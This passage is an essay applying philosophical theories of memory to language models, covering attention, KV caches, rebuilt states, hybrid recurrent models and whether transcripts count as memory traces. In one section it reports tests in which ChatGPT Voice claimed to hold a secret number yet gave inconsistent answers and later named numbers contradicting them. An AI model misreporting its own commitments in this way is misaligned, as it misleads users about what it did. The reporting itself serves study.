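It can also be hard to say which process has to be reliable. If someone recalls a dinner after two glasses of wine, the process might be recalling events, recalling dinners or recalling things while slightly drunk, and these may differ in reliability. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. De Brigard, following a suggestion by Lyons, would define the process as a particular computation, and count a memory as reliably produced if the variables stay within the computation's proper range. In De Brigard's earlier version of the theory, the computation used what the person had learned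 about which things tend to occur together to work out which past experience most probably led to the incomplete information the person now has. Defining the process as a computation makes the generality problem partly scientific, because researchers would have to find out which computations the brain performs.

### Forgetting, infancy and other people's pasts

McCarroll argues that the simulation theory makes remembering too easy. Photographs and other people's stories contain information about many events that a person has forgotten. If remembering requires only a working construction system and information from any source, people could in principle remember almost everything that has happened to them. McCarroll thinks this leaves the theory unable to explain ordinary forgetting, or why adults recall almost nothing from before the age of two to four. A causal theorist can explain both by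 saying that traces decayed or never formed. A simulation theorist who gives the same explanation still has to allow that the person could remember without a trace.

McCarroll's objection seems too strong as an argument about forgetting. The theory allows people to remember without a trace, but not without information, and nobody photographed or described most forgotten breakfasts. Michaelian also argued later that explaining forgetting requires traces. The objection is stronger where outside information exists, because the theory then seems to count too many things as memories.

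McCarroll gives the example of Salvador Dalí, who wrote that he remembered being in the womb "as though it were only yesterday". If someone's construction system is working properly and they picture their time in the womb accurately, the theory seems to count this as remembering. Michaelian replies in *Radicalizing simulationism* (2024) that the theory can explain why people don't remember early childhood, but can't rule out memories from before birth. Michaelian concludes from this that the theory should stop requiring the event to belong to the person's own past, so that remembering is simply imagining a past event.

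McCarroll had warned that accepting such cases would make it hard to say why people can remember their own births but not other people's. The revised theory avoids the problem by allowing that people can remember both. It also seems to allow that a well-informed historian can remember the Battle of Waterloo. That would be a good reason to reject the theory if a theory of memory should fit what people ordinarily call remembering. Michaelian doesn't accept that standard, and has written that the theory "was emphatically not designed to respect those intuitions". But the scientific evidence concerns how people construct representations of events, and it is not clear how such evidence could show that imagining Waterloo counts as remembering it.

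Andonovski and colleagues raise a different worry about giving up the boundary between memory and imagination. If the same processes produce memories and imagined events, people would still remember their pasts, but scientists may have no distinct system of episodic memory to study. The researchers think this could cause serious problems, since both science and the law rely on memory. They also argue that recent evidence still points to some mechanisms specific to memory.

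### Whether simulation and traces are compatible

De Brigard defended a version of the simulation theory in 2014 and now argues that the theory should include memory traces. Suppose he and his friend Andrea both watch a boat capsize, and the next day only he can recall it. They saw the same event, so something must have persisted in him but not in her. Animal experiments also provide evidence for traces. When researchers gave animals the drug propranolol just after reactivating a memory, the animals lost what they had learned in that particular setting, but their other memories were unaffected. This is hard to explain unless the drug changed something in the brain tied to a specific experience.

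De Brigard thinks of a memory trace as a disposition rather than a stored picture. On his account, an experience leaves a network in the hippocampus and cortex disposed to return, given the right cue, to roughly the state it was in at the time. The network is also connected to neurons involved in other experiences, so what the person recalls can include things that weren't part of the event. Later learning can also change what the person recalls. De Brigard memorized the chorus of "A Hard Day's Night" before he knew any English, and years later he understood the words for the first time while remembering them.

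De Brigard believes that accepting traces of this kind would end the conflict between the two theories. Michaelian, Álvarez and Openshaw (2025), in *Is De Brigard a simulationist?*, reply that the two sides disagree about whether remembering requires an appropriate causal link to the event, not about whether traces exist. Michaelian's theory already includes traces, and most causal theorists now accept that people construct memories. De Brigard leaves the causal question "for another day". Until he answers it, Michaelian and colleagues argue, nobody can say whether he is a simulation theorist or a causal theorist who accepts construction. Writing alone, Álvarez interprets De Brigard as holding that an account of remembering must include a causal link through a trace, which would put him much closer to the causal theory.

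De Brigard may be trying only to explain how remembering works, not to give necessary and sufficient conditions for it. Michaelian and colleagues reply that he presents his view as an alternative to theories that do give such conditions. They also doubt that the two theories would differ clearly if theorists could hold either one without saying whether a causal link is necessary.

De Brigard's proposal shows that someone can consistently believe both that people construct their memories and that they use traces to do it. But suppose his trace of the capsizing boat had faded completely, and he later pictured the event accurately using only what another witness had told him. A causal theorist would say he had relearned what happened, while Michaelian would say he remembered it if his construction system was working properly. De Brigard's account of what traces are doesn't settle which of them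 is right.

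## What a model keeps of its earlier computation

Causal theorists think that remembering requires something left over from the event, while simulation theorists think it requires only a reliable way of reconstructing the event. To apply either view to a language model, we need to know what is left over when the model acts. Engineers can determine this exactly for models with published weights, because they know every operation the model performs, but they understand much less about what the leftover numbers represent.

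### How a token draws on earlier tokens

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates that vector in a series of layers. Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights Meta has published, has 80 layers and uses vectors of 8,192 numbers. Each layer first uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens, then processes each token's vector separately with a small neural network. Both steps add their results to the vector, so it accumulates information from layer to layer.

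Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, sets out the attention step in full. In a simplified version, let $x_i$ be the vector of token $i$ as it enters a layer. The model multiplies it by three matrices of weights to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The model then compares the query of token $i$ with the key of each token $j$ up to and including $i$. This gives a score $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values:

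$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{p \le i} e^{s_{ip}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

With two tokens and scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the result is mostly the first token's value. The sums stop at $i$, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Each layer does this several times in parallel with different matrices, and each copy is called an attention head.

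Information can therefore move up through the layers at one token's position, and from earlier positions to later ones through the keys and values. These moves can come in many orders. For example, information can take three routes to get two positions along and one layer up, because it can move up at the first, middle or last position. There are $\binom{m+n}{n}$ routes that go $m$ positions along and $n$ layers up, which comes to 184,756 for 10 positions and 10 layers. What the model computed earlier can thus reach later tokens in many ways. But the number of routes doesn't show how much information travels along them, or whether the model uses any of it to explain its earlier actions.

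Information can't pass directly from a higher layer to a lower one. If the model works something out only by layer 70, later tokens can use it only from about that layer upward, unless the model writes it out as a token.

### What the cache holds and what it leaves out

To process a new token, the model needs the keys and values of the earlier tokens but not their queries. The serving software therefore stores the keys and values in the KV cache and discards the rest. In each layer, Llama-3.1-70B has 64 query heads, which share 8 sets of keys and values to save space. Each key and each value has 128 numbers, and each number usually takes up 2 bytes. For one token, the cache needs

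$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 328 kB. The first 2 in the formula is for the key and the value, and the last is for the bytes. A conversation of 10,000 tokens fills about 3.3 GB, which is why services don't keep caches for long. By the same calculation, GPT-2-small, a much older model that Pakniyat uses as an example, needs only about 37 kB per token, because it has 12 layers with 12 heads of width 64.

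The size of the cache is a poor measure of how much information it contains. Llama-3.1-70B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify the token at a given position. The cache entry for that token is more than 100,000 times larger, yet anyone with the weights could compute it from the text.

| | Is it still there afterward? | Can running the same model on the same text restore it? |
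|---|---|---|
| Keys and values at every layer | Yes, while the cache lasts | Yes, up to rounding |
| Queries, attention weights and other activations | No | Yes, up to rounding |
| Probabilities of each possible next token | No, unless the software saves them | Yes, up to rounding |
| The random number that selected a token | No, unless the software saves it | No |
| The selected token | Yes, in the transcript | It is part of the text |

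Rerunning the model can recover everything on this list except the random number. Suppose the token "4" has a probability of 0.5, and the software selects it whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.5. Draws of 0.03 and 0.49 both produce "4" and leave identical transcripts and caches. If the shopping agent bought four cartons partly because of such a draw, its state can account for why four was a likely choice, but nothing in the model accounts for the result of the draw.

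The model computed the probability of "4" at the position of the token just before it, so the activations that made "4" likely were at that position. The model computed a key and value for "4" itself only after the software had selected it. An explanation based on the state behind the choice would therefore have to draw on positions before the "4". The states at the "4" and after it show how the model processed a choice that the software had already made.

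### Why rebuilding restores the same states

Suppose a server discards a cache and later runs the model over the same transcript. Before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on which token it is and, in some models, on its position. The first layer's attention step combines the vector with information from tokens at or before that position, and the small neural network that follows handles each vector separately. So after the first layer, the vector depends only on the weights and on the tokens up to that point. The same is true after every later layer, because each one processes the vectors in the same way.

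Later text therefore cannot change the keys and values of an earlier token. Pakniyat proves this, and also that a cache plus one new token gives exactly the same prediction as processing the whole text from scratch. Mathematically, it makes no difference that the model wrote its words one at a time and the server later processes them all at once.

In practice there are small differences, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of addition. In bfloat16, a common 2-byte format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding 1 and 1 first and then 256 gives 258. Hardware usually keeps running totals more precisely than this, so the real errors are much smaller. But a server may add numbers in a different order when it processes a long text at once or handles other users' requests at the same time. If two possible next tokens are almost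 equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher.

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* says that a response is identical to what the user would get without caching. Sampling can make two responses to the same prompt differ anyway, so this is best understood to mean that caching doesn't change how the model produces its response. That fits Pakniyat's proof, if one ignores rounding.

### Thinking of a secret number

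A person can choose a number without telling anyone. Asking a language model to do the same is a good test of what its cache can hold.

Suppose a user asks a model to think of a number from 1 to 10, and it replies "Done". Its activations may already favor some numbers, so that if the user now asked for the number, the model might answer 7 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.3. This leaning can be present in the cache and can affect later tokens. But it results entirely from the weights, the user's request and the word "Done", so a rebuilt cache would contain it too. Neither 7 nor 3 has been chosen yet, because the software draws random numbers only to select tokens, and it has not yet selected a token that names a number. If the user made 100 copies of the conversation and asked for the number in each, about 60 would give 7 and about 30 would give 3, and no copy's answer would be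 more correct than another's.

If the probability of 7 were 0.999, nearly all the copies would say 7, and it would be more natural to say that the model had a number in mind. Still, the model would have the same number in mind in every conversation with exactly the same opening, and anyone with the weights could find out that number.

Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, take a stronger position, writing that a decision the model doesn't put into tokens "leaves no trace anywhere in the hardware". Their proof, which builds on work by Baldelli and colleagues, uses a guessing game in which two secret numbers both fit the answers so far but require different answers to the next guess. The model's reply depends only on the transcript and new random draws, not on which number it "intended", so any reply is correct for at most one of the two numbers.

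The proof assumes that, given the same transcript, either number could have been the intended one. That is true of a number picked at random and never written down, so the proof rules out a hidden random choice. But the assumption fails if the weights and the opening words already determine the number, so the proof doesn't rule out a stable preference that the model could in principle work from on every turn.

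A model can get around the problem by writing the number in its hidden reasoning and using it later, if the service keeps that reasoning. Kocakir and Ugurdag note that it isn't clear from the public documentation whether consumer voice assistants do this.

They also tested ChatGPT Voice in five games of Bulls and Cows, in which one player picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, that player tells the other how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but in the wrong place. In every game, ChatGPT said it had picked a number, but at some point between the fourth and seventh turns, no number fit all its answers. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility. When a program guessed 73685, ChatGPT answered that two digits were in the right place. In four games, it named a number when asked at the end, and each number contradicted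 at least four of its earlier answers. In the fifth game, it said it had forgotten.

These results fit the theory but don't establish it. A player with a fixed number who makes mistakes comparing digits would also give contradictory answers, and models are bad at this kind of comparison. Consistent answers wouldn't have shown that the model had a fixed number, either. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a player who has no number and answers each guess as if the secret were chosen at random from the numbers still possible. Guessers needed 5.92 guesses on average against this player, the same as against an honest one. They propose that software outside the model pick the number and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it before the first guess, so the user can check afterward that nobody changed it.

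The agent's egg order differs from the secret number because the agent wrote down what it chose. But its reason for choosing four may be more like the secret number. If the agent never wrote a reason down, any reason it left behind must be one that its weights and the text already determined.

### What services keep between turns

How long a cache lasts depends on the service. Anthropic keeps one for at least five minutes by default, or for an hour at extra cost, and the period restarts each time a request uses the cache. It holds caches in memory only and deletes them soon after they expire. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI offers a minimum of 30 minutes or 12 hours. For many older models, a cache typically lasts 5 to 10 minutes without use, but a setting can extend this to 24 hours. Even within these periods, a request can reuse a cache only if it reaches a machine that has a copy,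 and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it will.

According to Anthropic, each request to Claude caches the input but not the response. Even when a user quickly asks a follow-up question, the service retrieves the cache for the older turns and processes Claude's last reply as new input, rather than reusing the states from when Claude wrote it. OpenAI's automatic caching for recent models seems to work similarly, because its cached section ends after a message from the user, the developer or a tool, not after the model's own reply.

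So on these services, a user who asks "why did you buy four cartons?" a few seconds after the purchase may be asking a model that has rebuilt its states for that purchase by reading its own output back. The question of whether rebuilt states can count as memory traces therefore applies to ordinary follow-ups as well as to conversations reopened the next day.

The rebuilt states match the originals only if the service also keeps the hidden reasoning. Anthropic keeps it by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, Haiku 5.5, and all Fable and Mythos models. For other Claude models, the service keeps the reasoning while the agent is receiving only tool results, but removes all of it when the user sends an ordinary message. An agent using one of these models could therefore have its reasoning available throughout a shopping trip and lose it when the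 user asks for an explanation.

### When a kept cache and a rebuilt one differ

Rebuilding restores the original states only if the weights and tokens are unchanged. Several ordinary events change one or the other.

Removing hidden reasoning can change what a model keeps of its earlier computation. Suppose a model reasons that a large household needs four cartons, places the order, and tells the user what it bought. It computes the keys and values for that message while the reasoning is still in its input. If the service then removes the reasoning, it has to recompute the message's keys and values without the reasoning. The wording of the message stays the same, but its new keys and values no longer reflect the reasoning that led to it.

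Anthropic and OpenAI both reuse a cache only as far as the new input matches the old input exactly. When a developer replaces older turns with a summary or clears an old tool result, the service has to recompute everything from the first changed token onward. In some sessions, Claude Code now automatically summarizes a long conversation that has been idle for almost an hour, shortly before the cache expires. The user's next message then goes to the model with the summary in place of the full history.

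Some software uses a rolling window instead, giving the model only the latest tokens, up to some limit (1,024 for GPT-2-small). Once the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest. The software can then keep the cache entries for the remaining tokens or recompute them. The text in the window is the same either way, but only the kept entries reflect the dropped token, because the model computed them while that token was still in the window.

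In Olmo-3-7B-Think, one of the models in *Memento*, 24 of the 32 layers attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens. Rebuilding the model's cache from the full transcript still works because the same limits apply the second time, but rebuilding it from only the last 4,096 tokens doesn't, because the states for those tokens originally drew on earlier text.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that when a user switches to a different model, the next turn is slow because it can't use the cache. The new model has to process the whole conversation with its own weights. The states it computes reflect how it interprets the earlier model's purchase, and they may differ a lot from the states that led to the purchase.

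Changes to settings are easier to miss. Anthropic writes into the input settings such as whether the model should reason before answering, so changing one partway through a conversation changes the text the model receives. The user sees the same conversation, but the model's states are rebuilt from slightly different tokens. Something similar can happen if software stores the conversation as text and later splits it into tokens differently.

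### States that outlast the text behind them

In most of these cases the service throws away the old states, so nobody can tell what effect they would have had. Two groups of researchers kept the old states for comparison.

*Memento* reports the first experiment, on models that summarize their reasoning and then drop it. To measure how much the cache for a summary matters, the researchers ran one of these models, based on Qwen3-8B, in two ways. Normally, the model computes the keys and values for a summary while it can still attend to the reasoning it is summarizing, and it keeps them after that reasoning is gone. In the comparison, the model wrote each summary the same way, but the researchers then discarded the cache and rebuilt it from the problem and the summaries alone. Rebuilding the cache caused the 15-point drop in accuracy, from 66.1% to 50.8% on 30 problems.

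This drop probably reflects more than lost information, because *Memento* trained the model with the richer states, and the rebuilt ones were unlike anything it had learned to use. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode into an unrelated block of reasoning, then trained a small separate network to read the digits from the cache. From the states of that block's summary, the network identified about 65% of the digits in one model and 71% in a larger one, compared with 10% by guessing. The words of the summary contained no information about the passcode.

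The network could even recover some digits from the next summary, which the model wrote after the block was gone, with 27% accuracy for the smaller model and 23% for the larger. From a summary that came before the passcode, it did no better than chance. So the information had passed from one summary's states to the next without appearing in any text. These results show that another network can find the passcode in the cache, but not that the language model could have reported it.

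In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models themselves can use such leftovers. They gave three models 600 short histories in which some facts changed. In one, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, while Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. A later record changes the creator to Andrew Stanton. The models then had to name the creator's employer, both now (Pixar) and according to the earlier records (Dark Horse Comics).

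The researchers prevented the models from attending to the outdated record about Mignola. In one condition they left all the later states as they were, and in another they recomputed those states with the record hidden. Recomputing them lowered accuracy on questions about the earlier facts by 20 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model. Qwen3-32B scored 97% with the record fully visible, 82.3% with the record hidden and the later states unchanged, and 44.8% with those states recomputed. The unchanged states therefore made up for much, but not all, of the loss of access to the record.

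Recomputing states can also change the positions of tokens, so Zhou and colleagues tested whether this caused the loss of accuracy. When they removed the hidden entries and moved the later ones up without recomputing their content, accuracy hardly changed. In 520 of the 600 cases, the correct answer's name was still in the visible text, and nearly all of the loss occurred in those cases. The models could still read "Dark Horse Comics", but had lost the link that made it the answer.

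The old states sometimes made answers worse. Recomputing them improved Qwen3-32B's answers about the current facts from 84.2% to 95.7%, presumably because the original states still reflected the outdated creator. But this interference is informative for anyone who wants to know what a model was working from at the time.

In a simpler test, an early record gave a duration as 12 hours, and a later record changed the number to 18, with an instruction to use the earlier unit. With the early record hidden but the later states intact, Qwen3-32B gave the complete answer, "18 hours", in 36 of 60 such cases. When the researchers deleted the early record and recomputed the cache, the model did so in only 3.

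These experiments were about facts the models had read, not reasons for their own actions. If the same is true of reasons, an agent could lose the connection between an item on the list and an item in the cart when its software clears old material and rebuilds the cache, even if both items are still in the transcript.

### Models that also keep a recurrent state

A growing number of models combine attention with recurrent layers, which don't store a separate key and value for every token. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, explain that a recurrent layer updates a fixed-size state with each new token, so a single number in that state can combine information from many tokens. They mention Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Nemotron 3 Super as large models of this kind. These hybrid models keep recurrent states as well as a KV cache from their earlier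 computation.

The recurrent state also depends only on the weights and the tokens so far, so running the model over the full transcript restores it up to rounding. Deleting a single fact from the state is much harder than deleting one from a KV cache, because no separate entry corresponds to that fact. If a service keeps using the same state, deleting a fact from the text doesn't remove what that fact contributed to the state. Fu and colleagues also showed that these contributions can affect a model's later behavior. They took pairs of conversations that differed in a rule given earlier, and moved the recurrent state from one to the other while leaving the attention cache unchanged. This shifted the model's later decisions toward the rule in the conversation the state came from.

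In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested the attention cache and the recurrent state separately in two small hybrid models, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. They let a model process some text, reset one of the two, and then asked a question. The models could still look up items from the text with only the attention cache, at 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy, but couldn't do this at all with only the recurrent state.

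For instructions about how to answer, the results were reversed. In one example, the text included an instruction to answer only in French, and the user then wrote "Hello, how are you?" in English. With only the attention cache, the model replied in English. When asked which language it was supposed to use, it correctly answered "French", but still in English. With only the recurrent state, it replied "Bonjour!" Across many tests, the models used the requested language about 1% of the time with the attention cache alone, but kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy with the recurrent state alone.

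Resetting half of a model's state creates a combination that never occurs in normal use, and that alone might disrupt the model's behavior. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the attention cache from one text with the recurrent state from another, so that both halves came from normal processing. The two texts gave different values for the same item and specified different languages for the answer. In at least 99% of cases, the answer contained the value from the text that supplied the attention cache, in the language specified by the text that supplied the recurrent state.

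Models with only the recurrent state also made a mistake that people make with word lists. They often answered that "sleep" had been on a list of related words when it had not, while models with only the attention cache answered correctly. The recurrent state seems to preserve the list's topic but not its exact words.

The experiments show that a hybrid model can correctly name an instruction using a part of its state that doesn't make it follow that instruction. If someone asks such a model why it answered in French, it could truthfully point to the instruction by looking it up in the text, without drawing on the state that made it answer in French. In normal use, though, the model has both parts, and the experiments don't show that its explanations rely only on attention.

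## Does a cache or a transcript count as a memory trace?

Engineers who store KV caches disagree about whether to call them memory. *Real Long-Term Memory for AI* (2026) describes a system that writes a model's keys and values to disk and restores them byte for byte. A model that can attend to only 16,000 tokens at a time can then reuse what it computed from a history of 50 million. The paper calls this long-term memory and avoids the word "cache". *KV-LTM* (2026) proposes storing a cache for every session, but calls the session's text the "memory of record" and describes the cache as a way to avoid reprocessing it. If the cache expires, or a change of model makes it useless, the system goes back to the text.

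People in online discussions of transformers often argue that keeping a cache can't turn rereading into remembering. On this view, the text is the real memory, and the cache only saves time, since it contains only results the model would otherwise compute again. They conclude that whenever the model writes a token, it might as well be seeing the conversation for the first time.

### The argument from equivalence

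Applied to the egg order, the argument has six steps:

1. If one server keeps the cache and another rebuilds it from the same text with the same weights, both end up with the same keys and values.
2. What the model says about the purchase depends on its weights, those keys and values, the new question and random draws, but not on where the keys and values came from. The two servers therefore give the same answers with the same probabilities.
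3. Whether a model remembers depends only on its present states and what it does with them.
4. So either the model remembers the purchase on both servers, or it remembers it on neither.
5. On the second server, the model has only reread the transcript, and rereading a record isn't remembering.
6. So the model doesn't remember the purchase on either server.

Pakniyat's proof supports the first two steps, apart from rounding, as long as the transcript is intact. The first step fails once the software has summarized or edited the transcript, as experiments in *Memento* and by Zhou and colleagues showed, so the argument doesn't apply to those conversations.

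The first four steps don't favor either answer. Someone who already believes that a model with its original cache remembers could use them to conclude that a model with a rebuilt cache remembers too. The conclusion depends on the fifth step, which uses "reread" ambiguously. The server has the model process the transcript before it starts to answer, but the model may then use the restored states around the purchase, or it may only look up the words.

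A causal theorist would reject the third step, because on a causal theory, remembering depends partly on where a state came from.

### Identical states with different histories

Many ordinary properties depend on history. Two car doors can have identical dents, although only one was dented in a particular crash. Many philosophers think some beliefs depend on history too. Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* discusses an example from Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge, in which a distant planet is just like Earth except that another substance takes the place of water. A person on Earth and their twin on that planet behave in exactly the same way, but only the person on Earth has beliefs about water. Their beliefs differ because their histories differ, even though those histories play no part in what either is doing now. So it is at least coherent to say that only one of two models remembers,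 even if both have the same states and give the same answers.

The causal theorist still has to identify a relevant difference in history. The discussion below extends Martin and Deutscher's theory from people to language models, and takes "experience" to mean the processing that happened during the act, whether or not the model is conscious.

A kept cache contains the vectors the model computed when it chose the eggs. A rebuilt cache contains new vectors computed from the transcript. The photo and the rest of the text before the "4" caused both sets of vectors, and the first set affected the second only through whatever words the model wrote at the time. The two sets are like two prints from the same photographic negative. The second print shows the same scene even if the first has been destroyed, because it was made from the negative.

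A cache saved to disk and later restored contains copies of the original vectors. A causal theorist can therefore accept that a memory trace survives when a server copies the cache, compresses it or moves it to another machine, but deny that the trace survives when the server discards the cache and recomputes it from text.

This difference can matter. Suppose a hardware fault altered some of the vectors while the agent was processing the photo, but the agent still chose "4". A kept cache would contain the altered vectors, which could affect what the agent later says about the purchase. A rebuilt cache would contain the vectors that the text and weights normally produce. Researchers can create such a difference on purpose with concept injection, which adds a vector representing a concept to a model's activations without changing the text.

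In normal operation, the text and weights completely determine the cached states, so a rebuilt cache is as good as the original for someone who only wants an accurate explanation. But if anything else affected the model at the time, only the original cache could show it.

Human memory may not preserve states either. Neurons stop firing after an event, and De Brigard thinks that what remains is a disposition to return to roughly the same state. A model that has its transcript is also disposed to return to its earlier state. But for De Brigard, the experience itself creates the disposition. The model had most of its disposition before it bought anything, since it would have entered the same state whenever it received the same photo and instructions. The purchase didn't change the agent's weights, and it added only the agent's text and the store's reply to the transcript.

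### What an output token preserves

Unlike the rest of the rebuilt state, the "4" was caused by the state the model was in when it chose, and it carries a little information about that earlier state.

Suppose Smith considers two possibilities equally likely. In the first, the agent had clearly represented the order as one for a large household and would have written "4" with probability 0.9. In the second, it was wavering between one carton and four and would have written "4" with probability 0.5. When Smith sees the "4", the probability of the first possibility should rise from 0.5 to

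$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.5} \approx 0.64$$

So the token is weak evidence about the state that produced it, and Smith would not strengthen that evidence by asking the agent to repeat the token.

Someone who has the weights $W$ and the earlier text $x$ can compute that state exactly, as $s = f(x, W)$, without seeing the token. Seeing the token therefore adds nothing to what they know about the state. They learn only which of the possible tokens the software drew. If "4" had a probability of 0.5, learning that it was drawn gives them $-\log_2 0.5 = 1$ bit of information.

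Written reasoning preserves more. Suppose the agent wrote "this is a large household, so four cartons" before it ordered. Its earlier states produced those words, which then helped cause its later states. If the service keeps the words, the states rebuilt after that point are partly an effect of what the agent was doing at the time, but only through the words. If the agent also represented something on the list as eggs but didn't write that down, the rebuilt cache contains that representation only because the same weights have processed the same photo again.

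On a causal theory, a rebuilt cache contains a re-creation of the agent's unwritten reasons, not a trace of them. It may contain a trace of what the agent wrote and did, but only if a trace can pass through text.

### Whether text can carry a trace

According to Álvarez, causal theories all require a causal connection to a past experience, sustained by a trace "originating in that experience". The parts of the transcript that record the purchase seem to qualify. The purchase produced them, they persist, and they affect the details of what the agent says. If the agent had bought two cartons, the transcript would record two, and the agent would report two. The transcript also has a separate feature for each detail the agent can report from it, such as the number of cartons and the number of eggs in each. This is roughly what Martin and Deutscher meant by a structural analogue.

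Being stored outside the network doesn't disqualify the transcript as a memory trace, since Martin and Deutscher imagine creatures that remember by means of a metal box. Sutton and Windhorst explain that these creatures don't inspect the box before they remember, whereas a student with marks on his palm has to read them.

The transcript is like the box in one respect, because a model processes it automatically, as part of its input, whenever it answers. But the model processes the user's messages, the web pages it has read and any text that someone else has inserted in its turn in the same way. The box would be a less convincing example of memory if it also held other people's letters and delivered them in the same way as the creature's own past. The cache is more like the box in another respect, because its vectors are already in the form that attention uses.

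The main objection is that the transcript resembles testimony. Gray's story also came from Kent's accident, persisted and determined the details of Kent's later account, yet Kent only relearned what had happened. Álvarez adapts a second example from Robins, in which Pete and Peggy ride a roller coaster together. Pete loses his memory of the ride after an accident, and Peggy then tells him about it from her own experience, so the information never came from Pete.

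The egg transcript contains both kinds of text. The agent's message about the four cartons is like Gray's story, because the agent produced the information it later reads. A confirmation from the store is more like Peggy's, because it comes from the store's own record of the order. On Martin and Deutscher's theory, an agent that reads either one is relearning what happened, but only the store's confirmation is evidence independent of the agent.

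Sutton and Windhorst think that even people who believe memory can extend outside the body should deny that Kent remembers, because he can relate only what Gray supplies. A similar test would be to give the transcript to a different model. If that model could give the same account, the transcript would be enough to explain it, and there would be no reason to credit the agent with a trace of its own. A different model could almost certainly report what the agent bought. The transcript therefore seems closer to a diary than to a memory trace, even though the act produced it.

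### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers give the best-known argument for treating a notebook as part of someone's mind. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address and goes too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, just as she believed it before she recalled it.

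They support this with four features of the case, which Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, treats as criteria for memory. Applied to an agent, they favor the memory file over the transcript in some respects:

| Criterion | Transcript in the same session | Memory file in a new session |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always has access to it | Yes, until the software cuts or replaces it | Only if the software loads it |
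| The information is easy to get | Usually, though models can miss things in long texts | Usually, since the file is short |
| The agent automatically accepts what it finds | Often, but it may correct its earlier statements | Often, but it may treat a note as out of date |
| The agent accepted the information when it was stored | Not always, since the software stores everything, including other people's words | Usually, since the agent chose what to write |

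Clark and Chalmers anticipate the objection that Otto could lose his notebook. They reply that people also temporarily lose mental abilities when asleep or drunk, and that a resource only needs to be reliably available when someone needs it. A file that the software loads in every session would pass this test, but a log that nobody shows to the model would not.

Even if this argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the agent remembers buying eggs. Otto's notebook gives him a belief about where a museum is, and people can believe facts about their own pasts without remembering the events, as the woman who visited the CN Tower does. If the memory file works like Otto's notebook, the agent has a standing belief that it bought 72 eggs, which is semantic memory.

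Michaelian objects that human memory doesn't meet most of the four criteria. People forget much of what they store, and they store things they never believed. They also sometimes reject what comes to mind, for example because it feels imagined. More fundamentally, a notebook is for keeping information unchanged, while human memory reworks information to build useful representations of past and possible events. Michaelian concludes that a notebook resembles memory but isn't memory. This conclusion covers only existing external devices, and Michaelian accepts that the mind could extend into the world in other ways.

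This objection counts against the KV cache as well as the transcript, because the cache keeps a separate, unchanging entry for each token. A recurrent state is more like human memory in this respect, because it blends information from many tokens. If memory had to be constructive at every level, a hybrid model would have some memory and an ordinary transformer would have none.

Requiring a memory trace to change over time seems too demanding. A person who used a perfectly stable trace to reconstruct a scene would still be remembering, and a language model can also construct an account from stable vectors. Michaelian's argument does show, however, that an exact record is not automatically a better memory than an inexact one, and it may serve a different purpose.

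### What researchers mean by memory in artificial agents

Some systems come closer to the philosophers' idea of a trace than a chat transcript does. Boyle and Blomkvist, in *Elements of Episodic Memory*, describe the agent architecture SOAR, whose "episodic memory" stores copies of past states of its working memory, including what it was sensing and which actions were possible. Part of a stored state can serve as a cue to retrieve the rest. This resembles a saved KV cache, where the model retrieves a value by comparing a query with a key. Boyle and Blomkvist note that SOAR's memory has few of the constructive features of human memory.

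Other artificial systems do construct from what they have stored. Researchers asked a humanoid robot called iCub to build the tallest tower it could from blocks, each of which it had previously encountered with only one other block, so it had to combine parts of different past episodes. Another system stores compressed images and fills in the missing parts on recall. It could correctly recall a digit on an unusual background, as people can recall a toaster in a bathroom, if it had given the image enough attention, in the system's technical sense of the word.

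Boyle and Blomkvist recommend the term "event memory" for such systems. It covers explicit memories that combine several details of a past event, but doesn't imply that the system senses that the event is past or that the memory is its own. They point out that AI researchers use "episodic memory" more freely than researchers who study animals, which could make people think that machines have more humanlike memories than birds do. Han and colleagues also recommend using terms from human memory to raise design questions, not as evidence that a language model's memory works the same way.

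DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, notes that some researchers ask only whether an animal remembers what happened, where and when. Scrub jays seem to pass this test, because they behave as if they remember what food they hid, where and when. The test works well enough for jays because nobody tells them where they hid their food, but an agent can get the same facts from a written record, such as a receipt.

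DeChant's proposals for safe memory would also make an agent's memory more like a notebook. Users would be able to read the memories, delete them and detach them from the rest of the system, and the agent wouldn't be able to edit them. These rules are sensible for a record that people may need to check, but they favor storage that Michaelian would call external over storage like the cache, which works well for the model but which people can't read.

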